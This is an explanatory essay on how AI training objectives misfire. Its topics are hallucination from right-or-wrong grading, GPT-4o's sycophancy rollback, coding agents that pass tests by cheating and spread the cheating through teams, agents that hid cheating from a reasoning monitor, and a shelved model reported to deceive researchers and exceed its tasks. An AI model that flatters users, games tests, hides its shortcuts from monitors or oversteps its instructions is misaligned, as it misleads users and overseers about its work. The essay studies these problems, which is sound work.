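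These measures will sometimes conflict. A new ranking might lengthen sessions and bring more people back after three months, while the share of users who regret their last session rises from 20% to 22%. The higher retention doesn't justify overruling the survey, because habit could explain the return visits. The release rule suggested earlier for the video service bars any change that raises income but also increases regret, so the company would have to keep the old ranking. It should also measure regret with a survey not used in training.

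## Training language models on text and on user approval

Unlike a social media feed, which picks from posts that people have already written, a chatbot composes its own answers. Its developers first train it to produce language and then to produce answers that people want, and the objective changes from one stage to the next.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers usually start with pre-training, which takes weeks or months and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then adapt in post-training. They give the model good answers to imitate, and then train it with rewards. Some rewards are based on people's preferences and others on automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct.

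| Stage | What training optimises | What users want that it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The probability given to the next word of existing text | True statements, and answers to the question asked |
| Imitation of good answers | The probability given to each word of a model answer | More care over the words that matter most |
| Reward for correct answers | The share of answers that pass a check | An admission of doubt when the model is likely to be wrong |
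| Reward for preferred answers | People's approval, or a prediction of it | Advice that turns out well, including for other people |

Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, so a fault that the tests miss can survive every stage. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests often overstate how useful a system will be because they do not capture the full complexity of real tasks.

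### Predicting the next word

During pre-training, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a passage. Its loss is the same logarithmic penalty as a typical spam filter's, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the average loss over the whole collection of text.

Learning to predict text teaches a model a lot, because knowing some chemistry makes it easier to predict the end of a chemistry lesson. But the loss only compares the prediction with what somebody wrote. If most pages on a subject repeat a myth, the model can lower its loss by repeating it too. Someone who types a question also wants an answer, but the most likely text after a question on an exam paper is another question.

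*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) examined the effects of this training. The models it tested were more accurate when the right answer was probable text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. One such task was decoding rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same whether the message is commonplace or strange. The researchers still thought it remarkable that a next-word predictor could do such a task at all.

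Those results describe the models of 2023. Many newer models also learn to write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps with some of the old failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3. One difficulty is that models process such a word in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in steps, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

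By 2025, reasoning systems had also solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, according to Bengio and colleagues. Their accuracy may still depend on how probable the text is, however. Researchers can test this directly by giving a new model the same task with probable and improbable answers and comparing its accuracy on the two.

### Why accurate text still produces false answers

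A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model outputs as fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training would produce hallucinations even if every page of the training text were accurate.

A language model may have to continue a sentence that begins with a person's name and "was born on" when that person's birthday appears nowhere in its training data. In ordinary text, a date comes next. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has an expected loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. A model that gives 99% of its probability to "a date I do not know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates has a loss of about 10.5. Training favours the first model, although the second is more honest. The first will state a false birthday 364 times out of 365.

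Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing writing with the simpler job of judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. Then, approximately:

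*share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share of test statements it misjudges*

If nothing in the data distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the judge is wrong about half the time, and nearly all the birthdays the model writes will be false. This result depends on the model being calibrated, meaning roughly that statements to which it assigns high probability are as common in its own output as in the training text. Pre-training pushes models towards calibration.

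When facts follow no pattern, a base model's share of false answers should be at least about as large as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. This builds on Alan Turing's idea that we can estimate how much we have not seen from how much we have seen only once. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The exact minimum is slightly lower, at about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples. Base models rarely get capital cities wrong, because those appear many times.

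A model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict text very badly. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a model that serves its users well should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Post-training therefore has to undo part of what pre-training achieved.

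### Imitating good answers

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI uses ideal answers written by people or existing models. The loss is normally the same as in pre-training, but the text is much closer to what users want, and the model learns to follow a question with an answer.

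The loss still weights all words equally. Suppose an ideal answer tells a patient to take "one large tablet". If the model gives "one" and "ten" a probability of 50% each, its loss on that word is 0.69. If it also gives "large" and "big" 50% each, its loss on that word is the same. Yet writing "ten" instead of "one" could put the patient in hospital, while nobody would notice "big" instead of "large".

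Imitation can also teach a model to sound more certain than it should. An expert who writes that a bridge opened in 1932 may have looked up the date, but the model learns only to state a date confidently. Kalai and colleagues cite 2024 research by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. Training on another model's answers saves labour, but the new model may learn the other model's errors as well as its skills.

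### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers can try to correct these habits with further training, but they need a way to measure whether it worked. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average by guessing. Guessing therefore scores higher than admitting ignorance however small *p* is, even when the model picks someone's birthday at random.

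Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers out of ten, but under its instructions an answer that admits ignorance could get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA:

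| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| No answer | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | **16.0** | **20.6** |
| Score if each error costs one point | **−4.8** | **−56.2** |

The model o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave wrong answers to more than three-quarters of the questions. When each wrong answer loses a point, GPT-5-mini scores much higher than o4-mini, but both score below zero, which is what a model would get for refusing every question.

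### Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer

One point is an arbitrary price for an error. To find a better one, suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. A guess with a probability *p* of being right is then worth, on average:

*p − L(1 − p)*

This is above zero, the score for not answering, when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Someone who wants answers only above a certain confidence *t* can set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

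*L = t/(1 − t)*

The table shows what this means for a model that is 60% likely to be right:

| Confidence required | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Don't answer |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Don't answer |

(The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) The spam filter from around 2000 followed the same rule. Its makers treated blocking one legitimate message as being as bad as letting through 999 spam messages, so the filter should block a message only when it estimates the probability of spam at more than 99.9%.

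The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question itself, an approach they call an open rubric. A model can then guess freely in a quiz and decline to answer when errors would be more harmful, and testers can check whether it does.

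A February 2026 experiment tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and declined to reply if its answers disagreed. On ordinary questions, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy in all four models, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they were still answering far too often.

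This shows that accuracy scores give developers a reason to reject a useful safeguard, but not how often they have done so. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on SimpleQA, so accuracy on one test did not decide that release. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, open rubrics also differ from ordinary use. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so the developer still has to choose a default.

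More capable models will still have to choose between guessing and declining to answer, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Small models can also identify questions they cannot answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a small model with no Māori, which can simply decline a question in that language, whereas a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

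The same problem arises inside training when a correct answer earns a reward and anything else earns nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that such rewards often make models' confidence less accurate and increase wrong answers in other subjects. The researchers had the model state its confidence, *q*, and added a term based on the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. In its simplest form the reward is:

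*c − (q − c)²*

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, the model scores 0.2 on average by stating 100% confidence and 0.36 by stating 60%, which is the highest possible average. The best confidence to state is always the true probability *p*, which scores *p*² on average. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also raises its average score by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. In the experiments, accuracy and calibration both improved. Unlike a fixed penalty, this method lets whoever uses the answer decide what level of confidence is enough.

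### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

A request for help wording a difficult letter to a sister has no correct answer to check a response against, so developers rely heavily on what people say they like. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The company says that how it chooses and weights these signals shapes the model's behaviour.

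On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

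The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's account gives no weights, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the two answers earn:

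*honest: 0.8 − 0.3w*

*flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w*

At a weight of 30%, the honest answer still scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69, but at 40% the flattering answer does, at 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each favour the flattering answer slightly could both pass their separate tests and still make it score higher when a developer combines them.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users who had the old one. The new version did well, but this was weak evidence that it served users better. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns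 of use, and the company had just trained the model on the same kind of feedback.

The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said the model "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about its tone and style, and they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI put the favourable numbers ahead of these impressions and released the update because users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

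This is OpenAI's own early assessment. It doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal, because several things changed at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI says only that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI also acknowledged that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Users can test a spreadsheet formula before rating it, but they usually rate advice about leaving a job or confronting a friend long before they find out how it works. As more people asked for personal advice, a thumbs-up therefore became a worse measure of whether the chatbot had helped.

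### Why people reward flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, examined 11 language models and then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. They added a third experiment for the version published in *Science* in March 2026, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

They first measured how often the models endorsed something a user had done or proposed, counting only answers that clearly took a side. On average, models endorsed the user's action 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions in another set, which included lying about a late document and copying a former supervisor's signature.

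The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The experiments tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged their side to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or critical. The table shows how the flattered participants differed from the rest.

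| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a warm or a neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with replies presented as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, participants' ratings of whether they were in the right differed by about one point on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologise or make amends differed by about half a point. In an exploratory analysis of letters written to the other person, 75% of participants who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

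People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their ratings of it but did not reduce its influence on them, and neither did making the style less warm.

A model trained on these ratings would learn to take the user's side. Measuring return visits instead would not solve the problem. Return visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions on a social media feed, but here people expected to come back more often to the chatbot that made them less willing to make peace.

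The size of the harm is less certain than its direction. Every participant got either approval or disapproval, because replies meant to be neutral often came across as approving, so the experiments can't separate the harm done by flattery from the good done by criticism. In the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been right. Participants reported their intentions immediately afterwards, and the researchers didn't check whether they later apologised. All the participants lived in the United States, and the Reddit verdicts reflect one community's standards. The 11 models, which included GPT-4o, are from an earlier generation, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots.

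### Rewards and tests that resist flattery

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Asking people a month later whether the advice had helped would reveal some regrets, but it would still leave out anyone else involved. A man who never apologised to his brother may be satisfied with the chatbot, and a survey of users would not include his brother. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, better feedback from users may improve direct alignment without improving social alignment.

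Developers could reduce this problem by showing both sides of the dispute to people outside the conversation and asking them to judge the advice. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to discuss the other person's point of view, so raters could check whether a reply does this. They also suggest that regulators require companies to measure sycophancy before release.

Such a test could reasonably start by measuring how often a model endorses users who are in the wrong. That rate would be a poor training objective by itself, because a model that criticised everybody would get a perfect score. The test also needs just as many cases in which the user behaved well, and a good model should tell the two apart.

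OpenAI also promised in May 2025 to test for sycophancy before release and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when A/B results look good. By September 2026 it had a formal alignment evaluation, described in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, that covers a wider range of faults and can block a model before the company's own staff use it.

That month, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, weeks before its planned launch. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers, and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected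 it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update despite its testers' doubts, but in September 2026 it held back a more capable model because of how the model behaved. The two decisions are not quite comparable, because most users would also object to a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A company would find it harder to withhold a model that users rated highly and that failed only a test for flattery.

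## Using automatic tests as the goal for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself, reading and editing files and running commands. Its developers can run the code it writes and check what it does, so they can reward the agent for passing tests rather than for giving answers that people like. This makes software seem an easier case than personal advice, but tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to write down, and a software team wants more than that from code it may have to maintain for years.

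### How tests become the reward

Most of the tasks come from open-source projects on GitHub. Somebody files a report of a fault, called an issue, and a programmer proposes a fix, called a pull request. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, review the change and merge it if they approve. The programmer usually includes tests with the fix.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, describes how to turn this history into training tasks. A program separates the merged change into the human-written patch and the tests, then returns the project to its state before the patch. The tests must fail on the old code and pass once the human patch is restored. The agent receives a description of the issue and writes its own patch, and its reward depends on whether that patch passes the tests. In one training environment in *Maco-RL* (2026), the reward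 is 1 if the patch passes every required test, including tests that existing features still work, and 0 otherwise.

Benchmarks grade finished agents in much the same way. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests.

The Qwen team calls every such check "only a proxy for human intent". The maintainers may have wanted something that depended on the project's conventions or on a private conversation and was not recorded in the issue or the tests.

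### Asking maintainers to review passing patches

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often maintainers would accept patches that pass the automatic tests. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues, without being told who or what had written each one. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason.

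Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Across the five models, a little over half of the patches passed the tests, and the maintainers would have accepted between a fifth and a quarter. METR's adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency raises acceptance to about a third. METR calculated that adjusted acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the passing patches.

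The standard error doesn't include uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would be roughly 17 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end, so the evidence that there is a gap is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

The maintainers gave three main kinds of reasons: some patches did not properly fix the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed at the core task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

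Fussiness about style does not explain the whole gap. METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable, and counted it as a success if it was more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches reached that level, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

METR is cautious about drawing conclusions from this. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

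The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. METR found that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the gap is widening or closing.

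### Evidence since March 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of METR's blind review with newer models. The closest work comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers wrote down in advance what they would require before merging a patch, and tests and language models then checked patches against those requirements. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

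One task was to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but if someone later changed where the function sends its text, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had therefore made bypassing the function a reason to refuse the patch.

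The harder version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October. Some of its requirements test thoroughness, such as noticing that a reported bug also exists in neighbouring code. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra had 42.8%. These results suggest that current agents still miss much of what maintainers want on difficult tasks. They can't be used to update METR's 24-point figure, because the tasks are different, no maintainer reviewed the patches blind, and Cognition designed the benchmark itself.

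Counting real merges would be cheaper than recruiting reviewers, but a merge doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer approved the change. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) sampled 2,019 pull requests and found that 95% had been merged by the person who submitted them. In 90% of cases, no other account had approved the change. Almost all pull requests were merged whichever model people used, so a better model had little room to raise the merge rate.

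Even careful reviewers can accept faulty code. Cognition found faults in human-written code that projects had merged, and in 80% of its newer tasks the reference solution differs from the one the project accepted. A merge also doesn't show that a change does what its author claimed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for performance problems, checks this in a pilot and counts a claimed improvement as reproduced only if the measured improvement is at least half as large.

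### When the tests are wrong

METR's main result concerns patches that pass tests when they shouldn't, but tests also fail correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

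The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for one task imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the issue, so a working patch failed if it gave the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but the original programmer had fixed three and the tests checked all three.

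METR's estimate of the same problem is far lower. Its maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Much of the difference comes from how the two groups chose their tasks. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed, which will always include any with an impossible test. METR's sample included failures by weaker models, which often fail because their code is wrong. METR's maintainers also judged patches by whether they would merge them, so if the tests rejected a patch that worked but was ugly, that would not have counted as a mistake by the tests.

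Neither figure applies to the benchmark as a whole. OpenAI audited only some of the 500 tasks, and those it found flawed make up about 16% of the total. METR found one case in 27, so the true rate could be as high as 19%.

OpenAI found that some of the answers had also been in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a setting from the software's later release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

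OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers marked 249. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. This time the faults included tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

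The best models had by then reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the models must have passed some of the broken ones, either because the tests were lax or because the models guessed or remembered what the tests required. Part of the score therefore doesn't reflect programming skill.

A test used in training penalises good code if it is too strict and rewards bad code if it is too lax. The Qwen team found tasks whose tests expected a spelling mistake in the output. It also found that poor tasks were much more common among those its model never solved, so a task isn't necessarily hard just because every attempt fails.

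### Poor work and cheating

A patch can pass its tests and still be poor work, even when the agent hasn't cheated. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists needless complexity, duplicated logic and fragile assumptions among the faults that tests miss. An agent games a test when it passes by a method that its instructions or the purpose of the task rule out, such as altering the test or finding the finished fix online. An observer can usually establish this from a record of the agent's actions, without judging its intent.

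Clumsy patches and copied patches call for different checks. A reviewer can spot a clumsy patch by reading it. But a patch copied from the project's own later history may look excellent, because a good programmer wrote it, so a reviewer could detect the copying only from the record of the agent's actions.

The Qwen team used such records during training. It built a monitor that looked through each agent's commands and web requests for forbidden shortcuts, and reduced the reward when it found one. Without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while honest performance fell sharply, much as Goodhart's law would suggest. These are the averages over three benchmarks:

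| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed using a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Tasks passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The improvement is large, but the monitor also determined which passes counted as honest, so any shortcut it missed would appear in the bottom row. Penalties can also lead agents to hide their cheating. The Harvard researcher Sumer Vaid cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which agents trained against a monitor of their written reasoning kept cheating but stopped revealing it there.

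Agents increasingly work in teams, which adds another difficulty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The design of each experiment was fixed in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail that test, or stop and report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to get round the faulty test.

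These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that accounted for about four-fifths of the agents:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' work, all of it honest | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

When teams of agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there were any cheats to copy. When Vaid gave the same instruction to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

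Vaid then linked agents in networks of 256, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. That comparison is partly correlational, because Vaid planted only the first cheat in each network and did not control which agents cheated later.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

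Vaid thinks agents treat the acceptance of an earlier cheat as permission to cheat, and many agents gave that as their reason. Many also copied rejected cheats, perhaps because these gave them working code for a test that no honest solution could pass. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every problem in these experiments had an impossible test, and Vaid planted most of the first cheats. Real projects may have fewer impossible tests.

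### Measuring the gap for one team

A team that wants to know how far to trust its own tests can copy the main features of METR's study and correct some of its weaknesses:

1. Write tests that the agent can't see or change. Lu and colleagues check theirs by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution and by submitting a valid solution that differs from the expected one. The tests need repair if the bad solution passes or the valid one fails.
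2. Keep a log of what the agent does, and treat a pass as a failure if the agent got it by a forbidden route. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that benchmark gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet. Following Vaid's advice, mark work as accepted only after the hidden tests.
3. Draw a random sample of passing patches and mix in human patches for similar work. Remove anything that shows who wrote them.
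4. Have the people who will maintain the code review them all, with a reason for every rejection. They should also see some patches that failed the tests.
5. Report the gap together with its error, including the error in the human baseline.

Suppose a company gives an agent 400 repair jobs, and it submits one patch for each:

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent patches that pass the hidden tests | 320 of 400 | 80% |
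| Passing agent patches that reviewers accept | 75 of 150 | 50% |
| Human patches that reviewers accept | 80 of 100 | 80% |

The adjusted acceptance rate is:

*pass rate × agent acceptance ÷ human acceptance = 80% × 50% ÷ 80% = 50%*

The gap is 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points. Of 400 jobs, 320 would pass the tests, but only about 200 would meet the standard of the company's own programmers.

The standard error of a share *p* based on *n* reviews is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This gives 4.1 points for the agent's acceptance rate, or 8.2% of its value, and 4.0 points for the human rate, or 5% of its value. The formula for the adjusted rate divides one acceptance rate by the other, so their relative errors combine as √(8.2² + 5²), or about 9.6%. On the adjusted rate of 50%, that is 4.8 points, and uncertainty in the pass rate adds almost nothing. The company should therefore report a gap of 30 points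 with a 95% range of roughly 20 to 40. Treating the human baseline as exact would have reduced the standard error to 4.1 points and made the result look more precise than it is.

Suppose the reviewers also see 40 of the 80 failing patches and accept four. That suggests 10% of the failing patches should have passed. Counting these raises adjusted acceptance by 20% × 10% ÷ 80%, or 2.5 points, and narrows the gap to 27.5 points. The 290 reviews would take nearly 100 hours at twenty minutes each, so a company would probably repeat them only when it changes the model or the kind of work.

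The company's next step depends on why the patches were rejected. If most of the 75 ignored the project's conventions, the company could add those conventions to the agent's instructions. If most failed to fix the fault, it needs better tests. It can also return the rejected patches to the agent with the reviewers' comments and have the new versions reviewed, which METR did not do. The human authors should get the same chance to revise, or the comparison will favour the agent.

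## Written behaviour rules and systems that stay uncertain about their goal

When a programming team adds its conventions to a coding agent's instructions, it states requirements that its tests left out. AI companies do the same for their models' general behaviour in long public documents, which they can also use in training. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a more basic change, in which a system treats any objective it receives as evidence of what people want and stays uncertain about the rest.

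### From written rules to a reward

A developer can put a rule in front of a model every time it answers, or train the model until it follows the rule without seeing it. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described one way to do this in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024):

1. A model receives a prompt to which a rule applies, along with the rule, and writes several answers with its reasoning.
2. A second model, the grader, also sees the rule and scores the answers. The developers keep the best ones.
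3. The developers train the model to produce those answers and that reasoning from the prompt alone.
4. The model then writes new answers, and the grader's scores become the reward.

Suppose the rule is to admit doubt, and the grader scores four answers 3, 5, 8 and 8. The average is 6, so a common training method makes the two answers that scored 8 more likely and the other two less likely, and it adjusts the answer that scored 3 the most.

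With a working grader, a developer can change a rule and rescore thousands of answers without recruiting new raters. Outsiders can also read the rules and object to them. But people still have to write the rules and enough difficult prompts, and check the grader against human judgement. The score is also still a proxy. If the grader accepts "I may be wrong" as an admission of doubt, a model can raise its reward by adding the phrase to every answer, even ones that are almost certainly right.

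### OpenAI's Model Spec and Microsoft's draft code

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consisted mostly of direct instructions to the model, with a chain of command for settling conflicts between them. On 29 October 2026 the company regrouped the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It described faithfulness as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

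OpenAI's updated Model Spec keeps the chain of command. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change.

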